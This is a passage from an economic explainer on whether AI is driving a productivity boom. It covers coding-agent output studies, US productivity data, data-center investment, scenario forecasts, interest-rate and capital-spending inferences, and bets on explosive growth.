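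| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Output with all three, compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | – | 1.3 times |

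The largest drop, from lines of code to files, probably matters least, because AI tends to write longer code for the same job. The drop after pull requests is more serious. Developers with all three tools submitted about 150% more changes for review but released only 30% more software. Before release, people have to review the code, fit it together and decide when a product is ready.

Demirer and colleagues fitted a simple model to the autocomplete results. If output at one stage rises by a factor G, output at the next rises by

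(0.75 × G^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The exponents correspond to an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the code coming in and the human work at that stage. Even if G were infinite, output at the next stage would rise only 59%. After all five later stages, the gain shrinks to about 9%. In this model, a tool that only wrote unlimited free code would barely change the amount of software that developers release.

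Supervised agents beat that limit, with 20% more releases, because they also help with later stages. Progress therefore depends on AI doing more of the work in those stages, and better models seem to help. Among the earliest users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gain in commits jumped after a new model arrived in November 2025. The developers in the study all adopted their tools by December 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of the much stronger models of late 2026.

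The study also counts releases without measuring their quality. A developer who ships 30% more versions, each with twice as many improvements, has gained far more than 30%. The team looked at app stores to see whether customers benefited. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no time for them. Either way, they add little to GDP, though the data leave out software companies build for their own use.

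Pethokoukis was probably referring to this study in June, when he cited research on coding gains that disappeared before products shipped. The study is less damaging to the first half of the Boom Loop, because an AI lab that writes better training code uses the code itself and doesn't have to persuade anyone to download it. The lab still has to review and test the code.

### US productivity in 2025 and 2026

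Brynjolfsson argued that AI had begun to lift the whole economy. In February 2026, he estimated that US productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% a year over the previous decade. His estimate, which Ma reports, followed a government revision that cut the count of new jobs in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The economy had still grown at a healthy pace, so each worker must have produced more than economists had thought.

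Brynjolfsson read this as the start of the harvest phase. He had also found a small group of "power users" who automated whole processes with AI agents and finished in hours what used to take weeks. He cautioned that confirming a new trend would take several more periods of sustained growth.

The revision explains only a small part of the jump. The 403,000 missing jobs were about a quarter of a percent of all US payroll jobs, while productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points. Even that part is uncertain, because the Productivity Institute's *U.S. Productivity Growth Revival Appears* notes that the records used for such revisions leave out unauthorized immigrants, whom many employers include in their headcounts. If the number left out grew in 2025, hours worked rose faster than the official figure shows and productivity rose more slowly.

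The faster growth continued in later data. The San Francisco Fed's *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* reports that business output per hour grew an average of 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026. The rate was 1.5% from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3% from 1996 to 2004, when firms were adopting computers and the internet.

The newest figures are for the third quarter of 2026. The first official estimate, reported in November by Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), was that output per hour rose at an annual rate of 3.6%. On December 8, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) revised this to 4.9%, the highest rate since 2020. An annual rate is how much productivity would grow if the quarter's pace continued for a year, so the increase over those three months was about 1.2%.

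Growth over a full year is less erratic. It was 2.4%, revised up from 2.1% in the bureau's first estimate, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The average since 1947 is 2.2%, so growth has recovered from a weak period to roughly the postwar norm. In manufacturing, productivity fell 0.1% over the year and has grown only 0.3% a year since late 2019.

Output per hour at nonfinancial corporations rose 5.0% over the year, which looks more like a boom. But these companies produce well over half of business output, so productivity in the rest of the business sector would have had to fall for both this figure and the one for the whole sector to be right. Differences in measurement probably explain some of the gap.

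### How 2.7% and 0.07% can both be right

*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies think tank, rejects the optimistic reading of the productivity figures. It relies on the San Francisco Fed's measure of total factor productivity, which adjusts for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. This measure grew 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while output per hour grew about 2.5%.

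Output per hour can rise while the adjusted measure stays the same. A bakery might keep ten bakers through a slump, when customers want only 800 loaves a day. Together the bakers work 100 hours a day and are idle for some of that time, so they make an average of 8 loaves for each of those hours. If two leave and the other eight make the same 800 loaves in 80 hours, output per hour rises 25%, even though the bakery has no new recipe or oven. The adjusted measure would not change, because the remaining bakers are only busier. An extra oven would not raise the adjusted measure either, which is true of any version of total factor productivity.

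By the same arithmetic, nearly 2.4 points of the country's 2.5% growth in output per hour came from more capital per hour, a more skilled workforce, and fuller use of workers and equipment. Brynjolfsson's 2.7% figure covers a slightly different period, but it also measures output per hour, without separating these sources.

CSIS argues that the main cause was labor hoarding. Firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021, then let their workforces shrink. The industries that had held on to the most workers later cut growth in hours the most. None of six measures of an industry's exposure to AI predicted where growth in hours slowed or where productivity accelerated. One of the measures was based on about two million conversations with Claude.

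CSIS also contrasts the recent record with 1995 to 2000, when output grew about 5% a year, well above its usual 3%. Since 2022, output growth has barely changed, while growth in hours worked has slowed, as it did after the 2009 recession. The latest official figures fit this pattern, with output up 2.6% over the year and hours up 0.2%. The lack of faster output growth is probably the strongest part of the argument against a boom, since output itself should accelerate under the Boom Loop.

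The hoarding explanation also has weaknesses, because a firm can let a surplus worker go only once. Productivity has grown about a percentage point a year faster than before for three and a half years, so hoarding could explain all of the extra growth only if firms began with a surplus of about 3.5% of their workforce. Each further year of fast growth makes this explanation harder to believe. The industry data also end in 2024, before coding agents became common.

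Low adjusted productivity does not rule out gains from AI either. If a company buys AI chips and its workers produce more as a result, the calculation attributes some of the gain to capital. If data centers are finished before firms learn to use them, capital rises first and total factor productivity looks weak, as in the J-curve. But a boom driven by new ideas should eventually raise this measure, and so far it has not.

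The evidence that AI raises productivity is better within particular industries. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) notes that since the arrival of generative AI, productivity in the information sector, which includes software and online services, has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the economy overall. The sector can't raise the national figure much by itself. If it produced 5% of output and its productivity grew 10 percentage points faster than elsewhere, it would add half a point to national productivity growth.

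Abdelrahman and Foerster (2026), in *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, found no strong evidence yet of a lasting shift, but thought the mixed signals resembled the early stages of the 1990s productivity surge. Carollo and colleagues were more doubtful. They thought AI had so far had only a small effect on national productivity, and attributed the recent pickup mostly to causes that predated the spread of generative AI.

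### Growth from building data centers

AI also adds to GDP before anyone uses it, because companies are building data centers. GDP includes investment, so a data center counts in the year its owner builds it, even if its chips later sit idle. This spending can support fast growth for a while whether or not AI has made anyone more productive.

Imported equipment reduces the amount that data center spending adds to GDP. GDP measures what a country produces, and statisticians calculate it by adding consumption, investment, government purchases and exports, then subtracting imports. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data center, including $6 billion on imported chips and servers. Investment rises by $10 billion, imports rise by $6 billion, and GDP rises by only $4 billion. The subtraction removes foreign production that the investment figure included, and doesn't mean that the imports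 made the country poorer.

Data-center spending also has to keep rising to keep adding to growth. If data-center construction goes from 1% of GDP to 2% in a year, it can add up to a full point to that year's growth. If it then stays at 2%, it adds nothing more. Some of the extra money also pays for higher prices rather than more data centers. Carollo and colleagues found that the building boom had made memory chips and other inputs more expensive.

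A building boom could come from the Boom Loop's fifth link, in which extra income pays for more AI, or from investors who expect future income. Until AI's customers pay for most of the construction, the spending is evidence of investors' expectations and doesn't much help to show whether the loop has closed.

### The $250 billion AI economy

GDP could also be missing part of what AI produces. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) imagined that all US data centers and AI labs were on an island that traded with the rest of the country. They estimated the island's GDP at about $251 billion in 2025, up from $42 billion in 2023.

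No official statistic measures this, so they estimated it from data centers' electricity use. They combined that with the characteristics of different chips to calculate how many hours the chips ran, then used rental prices to convert the hours into dollars. They assumed that half the computing trained new models and half ran existing ones for users. For 2025, this gave $110 billion of training and $164 billion of AI services, from which they subtracted $23 billion for electricity and workers from outside the island.

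In dollars, the AI economy grew about 145% a year. After adjusting for quality, Korinek and McKelvey put its growth at about 2,600% a year, or about 27-fold. Most of the difference comes from falling prices. They tracked the cheapest model at each level of test performance and found that the price of a given amount of text fell about 97% a year. Models also gave longer answers, which reduced the effective fall to 94%. A dollar therefore bought about 16 times as much AI work as a year earlier.

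GDP shows little of this for several reasons. The sector still makes up less than 1% of the US economy. Businesses buy many AI services to make something else, and GDP counts only the final product, just as it counts bread without adding the flour separately. A law firm's AI subscription raises GDP only if the firm provides more or better legal services. Statisticians also adjust for quality cautiously. Quality-adjusted price declines of 20% to 30% a year are unusual even in fast-moving fields such as semiconductors.

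Korinek and McKelvey calculated that the missing growth could be at most 2 percentage points in 2024 and 4 in 2025. Those figures assume that every improvement in AI passes directly into final output, which is very unlikely. Korinek and McKelvey did not claim that the error matters much for today's GDP.

The 2,600% figure is a reasonable measure of how quickly AI's capacity is growing, but a poor measure of how much better off it makes people. In their own table, the AI economy produced about $31 trillion in 2025, measured in 2023 prices, which is more than the whole US economy. Nobody would have bought that much AI at 2023 prices. People used the extra capacity because it had become cheap, often for tasks that were worth little to them.

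Korinek and McKelvey expect this to change if AI becomes a close substitute for workers. Customers would then compare its price with wages instead of the price of last year's model. Prices might fall more slowly or even rise, and growth in AI capacity would add to GDP much more directly. The economic half of the Boom Loop would begin at roughly that point.

### When the data could settle it

The Boom Loop and gradual adoption predict different patterns in these figures.

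| Series | If the Boom Loop is working | If adoption is gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | Growth passes the 3.3% of 1996–2004 and keeps rising | Growth stays around 2% to 3.5% for a decade or so, then fades |
| Total output | Accelerates clearly | Accelerates a little, while hours grow slowly |
| Adjusted total factor productivity | Rises quickly, including outside software | Stays weak, then recovers as firms finish reorganizing |
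| Industries | Gains spread to medicine, energy and manufacturing | Gains stay mostly in software and office work for years |
| Data-center construction | AI revenue pays for a growing share | Construction levels off if revenue disappoints |
| Spending on AI services | Takes a rising share of GDP as AI replaces paid work | Grows more slowly, because prices fall almost as fast as use rises |

At the end of 2026, the productivity and industry figures fit gradual adoption better than the Boom Loop, though they don't rule out that the loop is in its early stages.

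Even the modest speedup since 2023 will take time to confirm. Suppose recessions, measurement errors and other chance events move annual productivity growth about 1.3 percentage points above or below its average in a typical year. An average over n years is then uncertain by about 1.3/√n points. After three and a half years, the uncertainty is 0.7 points, so chance could plausibly explain a rise from 1.5% to 2.5%. It would take about seven years, until the end of 2029, for the rise to be twice as large as the uncertainty. Economists would then know that growth had picked up, though they might still disagree about the cause.

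Revisions can also change productivity figures years later. Daly recalls that data released in 1995 and 1996 showed no acceleration in productivity, and that later revisions put the start of the acceleration before 1995. Alan Greenspan, then Federal Reserve chairman, suspected a boom anyway, because the official numbers didn't fit what companies were telling him and how much they were spending on computers. San Francisco Fed researchers quoted in Fortune (2026) thought an AI boom might likewise "only become clear in retrospect". Executives were already reporting larger gains than the researchers could find in company revenue.

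A fast Boom Loop would be much easier to recognize than a slow one. If productivity growth rose by one percentage point a year from its present 2.4%, it would pass the average of the computer boom in 2027 and reach 5.4% in 2029. Ordinary data revisions or luck could not explain several years of such growth, although a short harvest phase might produce one or two. A loop as slow as the one in Jones and Tonetti's model could not be detected in the national figures before 2040.

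## What forecasters, investors and bettors expect

The national figures may not be conclusive before 2029, so anyone who has to plan sooner must rely on expectations. AI executives extrapolate from what they see in their labs, economists build models, investors put money into bonds and data centers, and a few people have bet on the growth figures. Their expectations range from almost no effect to an economy that doubles in under three years.

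### People who build AI

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that AI could push growth to something like 10% to 15% a year, according to Moll and Imas. Output would then double every five to seven years. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he referred to growth of 10% to 20%. In Davos he said that growth of 5% to 10% might come with 10% unemployment, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth*.

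His reasoning is close to the Boom Loop. He told Patel that once AI models were building the next models "and building everything else", the whole economy would move at about the same pace. He expected robots to take perhaps another year or two. But he worried that growth might reach 50% in Silicon Valley and places socially connected to it, and barely rise elsewhere. If the fast places produced a tenth of national output and the rest of the country grew 2%, national output would grow nearly 7% in the first year.

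Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, writing that growth could reach 30% a year or more in the following decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas take this to mean growth of 100% a year, but the phrase could describe much slower growth. Two doublings in a decade require about 15% a year and three require 23%, so Douglas may agree with Amodei.

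These people have seen unreleased models that outside economists have not, which is a good reason to listen to them about AI. But their companies raise money more easily if investors expect a boom. They also mostly say what "could" happen without giving a probability, so slow growth would not prove them wrong.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's economists are more guarded than its chief executive. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, September 2026) calculates what the US economy would look like at the start of 2030 under three sets of assumptions, without assigning probabilities to them.

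| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people use AI for | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks that AI changes | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on those tasks | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the final year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

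The third row is the product of the two above it, so modest growth can result from weak AI or from strong AI that few people use.

Only the extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth. Nearly half of its GDP gain comes in the final 12 months, so the economy could be on this path in 2028 without looking very unusual. The substantial scenario ends with growth close to the 4% to 5% that Moll and Imas consider a reasonable baseline.

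According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself, along with fast adoption. But most of the growth in that scenario is a one-time gain from automating office work, and almost none comes from compounding innovation. The stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI, because research still depends on physical work.

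Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of AI's effect on innovation a likely lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. Two of them, Korinek and Jones, had earlier helped build models in which that feedback makes growth explode. The new model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, and it stops at 2030, so it can't show whether 15% growth would last. More than one economist who reviewed a draft thought it underestimated how much AI could speed up technology, while others thought the extreme case was better treated as a thought experiment.

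Anthropic also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. It asked them what AI would be able to do by 2030, how much people would use it and how much time it would save, then ran the answers through the model. The typical answers implied GDP about 10% higher in 2030 than without AI, and about one respondent in ten held views in line with the extreme scenario. The respondents did not forecast growth themselves, so some might disagree with the model's results. They also disagreed about how much time AI would save on a task that suited it: about 30% expected no saving, while 49% expected it to cut the time at least in half.

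### What economists forecast

Most published estimates are much lower than Amodei's. In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) collected 14 estimates of how much AI would add to annual growth, all published between March 2023 and September 2025. The median is about 0.7 percentage points, using the midpoint of each range. Twelve are below 3 points, and the other two are 18 and 30.

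The gap is so wide because the economists made different assumptions about what AI would be able to do. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who produced the lowest estimate, assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. If AI saves 27% of the labor cost of each, the total saving is about 1.2% of labor costs. Since labor is only part of the cost of production, Acemoglu put the productivity gain at no more than 0.71% over the decade, or 0.07 percentage points a year. The calculation is reasonable for the AI of 2023, but it leaves out the possibility that AI learns to do many more tasks.

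The two highest figures come from models in which AI can eventually do almost everything, and neither is really a forecast. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh got 18% annual growth by assuming that AI automates all work within 20 years. The 30% figure comes from Epoch AI's GATE model. Ege Erdil, who led the work on it, said he did not personally predict average US growth of 30% over the next ten years.

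The 12 low estimates are also not independent of one another. The European Central Bank and International Monetary Fund studies in Cunningham's collection adapted Acemoglu's method, and the Bank for International Settlements took its assumed productivity gain from earlier estimates. If Acemoglu's method is too cautious, several of the other estimates are too.

From mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 69 leading economists, 52 experts from the AI industry and AI policy, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but economic growth of only 2.5% a year.

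Surprisingly, the AI experts' median forecast was no higher than the economists', even though people in the industry had heard the public predictions of 10% or 30% growth. The executives who talk about double-digit growth may not be typical of their field, although 52 experts is a small sample.

A median forecast can also look modest when forecasters see a serious chance of a boom. The economists put the chance of rapid AI progress at 14%. If one of them expected growth of 10% with rapid progress and 2% otherwise, that economist's average expectation would be 3.1%, but the most likely outcome would still be 2%. The survey also closed in the month that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, before most of the evidence that AI was speeding up AI research appeared. By November, the economist Gad Levanon expected growth of 3% to 4% a year through 2031 if the country avoided a recession, according to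 EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026).

### What interest rates imply

Bond investors lose money if they misjudge the future, which gives them a stronger reason to be careful than people answering a survey. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed using long-term interest rates to test whether markets expect AI to transform the economy. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which should raise interest rates.

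The standard formula is

r = ρ + γg

where r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, and g is expected growth in consumption per person. The term ρ measures impatience, and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, doubling people's income halves what an extra dollar is worth to them. Expected growth of 10% instead of 2% would then add 8 percentage points to real interest rates.

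Rates were far lower than that in 2026. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded 2.7% a year in May. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, that yield corresponds to expected growth of 1.7%. Fear of an AI catastrophe should also raise rates, because people who think they may die soon have less reason to save. The low rates therefore suggest that most investors were not confident of either rapid growth or catastrophe.

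The test is much weaker if investors think a boom is possible but not certain. Suppose they see a 20% chance of 10% growth for the next 30 years and an 80% chance of 2% growth. If the yield rose in line with average growth, it would rise by 1.6 points, but it would actually rise by less than 0.7. The bond pays the same amount either way, and that money would matter far more in the slow economy, where people would be 1.8 times as rich after 30 years, than in the fast one, where they would be 17 times as rich. Investors therefore price the bond mostly on its value without a boom. Even at a 50% chance of a boom, the yield would rise by only about 2 points.

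Several other things could keep rates low even if fast growth were coming:

- The investors who believe in it may not have enough money to move the bond market.
- If a small group of owners gets most of the gains, other households have no reason to save less, and some may save more because they fear losing their jobs.
- AI might create new things worth saving for. People who hoped to buy decades of extra healthy life would still value money highly after they became rich.

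Economists have debated these objections at length, and a podcast from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, covers the concentration of wealth and the new goods. Interest rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, large deficits force a government to borrow more, which pushes up yields even if nobody expects faster growth.

Government bond yields include a small premium for the risk that the government won't repay. Fast growth makes debt easier to bear, so an expected boom can also shrink this premium, making yields rise less than they otherwise would. Wachter and Wachter calculated that two extra percentage points of growth a year for 30 years would reduce US debt from about 120% of GDP to about 65%. They thought this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the rise in yields.

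The test can therefore rule out a widespread conviction that lasting growth of 10% is coming, but not a widespread belief that such growth has, say, a one-in-five chance.

### What technology companies' spending implies

Technology companies seem to expect something much bigger. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion. Wachter and Wachter asked how much more productive AI must have become to justify this spending.

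In their model, the amount of AI equipment a company wants is proportional to how productive that equipment is. They assumed that the $155 billion the five companies invested in 2022 only replaced worn-out equipment, and that a quarter of the equipment wears out each year, so the companies must have owned about $620 billion worth. The companies are on course to invest $2,452 billion between 2024 and 2027, or 3.95 times the value of that equipment.

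Let M be the factor by which the companies expand their equipment. They first have to replace a quarter of the old stock, then pay for the expansion, then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years:

0.25 + (M − 1) + 0.75M = 3.95

M is about 2.7, so the companies are investing as if AI had become about 2.7 times as productive. This result depends partly on Wachter and Wachter's estimate of $1,090 billion of investment in 2027, a year for which no company had issued formal guidance. If investment in 2027 only matched the 2026 level, M would be about 2.4.

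A boom of this size adds only about 5% to GDP by 2030, because AI accounted for about 3% of output before it became 2.7 times as productive. The enormous spending on data centers could therefore pay off without anything like explosive growth.

Wachter and Wachter get larger effects when they add possible further booms of the same size, with a 50% chance of one in 2029 and a 50% chance of another in 2030.

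| Further booms | Chance | Extra GDP by 2030 | Average addition to yearly growth, 2024–2030 | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 5% | 0.8 points | 8% |
| One | 50% | 20% | 2.8 points | 19% |
| Two, which they call the singularity | 25% | 58% | 8.3 points | 39% |

These probabilities do not come from investment data. The 50% figure was chosen because it represents maximum uncertainty, so the last two rows show what further booms would do but are not evidence that they will happen. Some predictions exceed even the last row. For example, Elon Musk said in May 2026 that the economy would probably double in five or six years.

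They inferred the chance of a boom after 2030 from the stock market. Dividends were only about 1% of share prices in May 2026, so if investors wanted a return of about 8% after inflation, they must have expected dividends to grow about 7% a year. A 4% chance each year of a boom that multiplies the AI sector by 2.7 would produce that growth. The whole economy would approach that growth rate only as AI came to account for most of output. But if investors wanted only 6%, the same share prices would imply dividend growth of 5% and a yearly chance of about 3%.

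The bigger problem is that the spending reflects only what managers believe. In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies laid far more fiber-optic cable than their customers needed. AI companies may also be overspending because each hopes to win a market that can't support them all. Wachter and Wachter tested this by assuming that each company expected to be the only survivor. The spending still implied productivity gains ranging from 2-fold at Amazon to about 6-fold at Oracle, so rivalry alone doesn't explain it, though a mistake shared by all the companies could.

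### Why the two markets seem to disagree

Bond yields suggest that investors expect ordinary economic growth, while spending on data centers suggests that companies expect extraordinary growth. These expectations are partly compatible, because the spending needs only a modest addition to GDP to pay off. An extra 0.8 percentage points of growth for a few years would hardly affect the yield on a 30-year bond.

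A data center is also worth far more if AI booms, while a bond pays the same amount whatever happens. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion and will be worth $60 billion in a boom but only $2 billion otherwise. At a 20% chance of a boom, its average value is $13.6 billion, so a company that could bear the risk should build it. As the earlier example showed, the same 20% chance would add less than 0.7 points to bond yields. So managers and bond investors could behave this differently even if they agreed completely about the future.

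Wachter and Wachter reach a similar conclusion in a model where booms keep arriving at random. People who are unsure whether they will get rich keep saving in case they don't, which holds safe interest rates down. With moderately cautious investors, the possibility of booms raises the safe rate by about half a percentage point and the extra return investors demand on stocks by about 3 points. With much less cautious investors, the safe rate rises by about 2 points, so the explanation depends on how cautious investors are.

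Interest rates might not rise much even during a boom. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, the return on capital after wear and tear rises only from 6.5% to 8.3% while the economy grows 15%. However, their model doesn't include households' decisions about how much to save, and the interest-rate test is based entirely on those decisions.

Some real disagreement probably remains. The managers of five companies work closely with AI and may be too optimistic about it, while bond investors include pension funds and foreign governments that may have thought very little about it, so neither market reliably measures what well-informed people expect.

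### A bet on 15% growth

In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen bet that US real GDP per person would rise by at least 15% within a year at some point before the end of 2033. Ben Moll and Andrew Ho bet that it would not. Moll and Alex Imas had argued that double-digit growth was extremely unlikely. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill staked $10,000 against Moll's $40,000, and Albanie and Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Ho.

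The bettors agreed to compare GDP per person in each quarter with the highest level it had reached up to a year earlier. If that peak was $70,000, GDP per person would have to reach $80,500 for the fast-growth side to win. Because the comparison uses the peak, a recovery from a deep recession doesn't count as a boom. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics someday include AI systems in the population. The fast-growth side wins as soon as official data show a qualifying quarter. Nobody set money aside in advance, so payment depends on the bettors' honor.

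MacAskill's side would win the bet with a single year of 15% growth, even if growth then collapsed. It would lose if growth were 14% every year from 2027 to 2033, although that would make Americans two and a half times as rich. Growth in the last year of Anthropic's extreme scenario would probably be just high enough to win, but most of Amodei's range would be too low.

Someone who risks $10,000 to win $40,000 breaks even on average if the chance of winning is 20%. Presumably MacAskill's side thought the chance was higher than that and Moll's side thought it was lower, perhaps much lower.

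The odds have the same problem as bond yields, because the bettors adjusted the payments for inflation but not for how much richer everyone would be after a boom. If an extra dollar were worth only half as much after a boom, the break-even chance would be one in three. This makes the bet less attractive to believers in fast growth and more attractive to skeptics, who would have to pay only when they could easily afford it. MacAskill may value his winnings differently, since they would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks.

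In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok sided with Moll but thought the disagreement was genuine. In November, EconoTimes described a larger wager in which Moll could lose $80,000. It placed Dwarkesh Patel on the fast-growth side and the economist Robin Hanson on the other, but the August terms list neither of them.

Earlier bets allowed much more time. Matthew Barnett, one of the researchers who worked on GATE, bet that world output or energy use would exceed its previous peak by 30% in some year before 2043, according to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes a $5,000 bet that runs to the end of 2044. Karnofsky suspected that AI would transform the economy but was unsure whether the change would be good or bad, so he can win if it is dramatic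 in either direction. If growth stays ordinary through 2033, Moll and Ho will win their bet about ten years before these bets are due.
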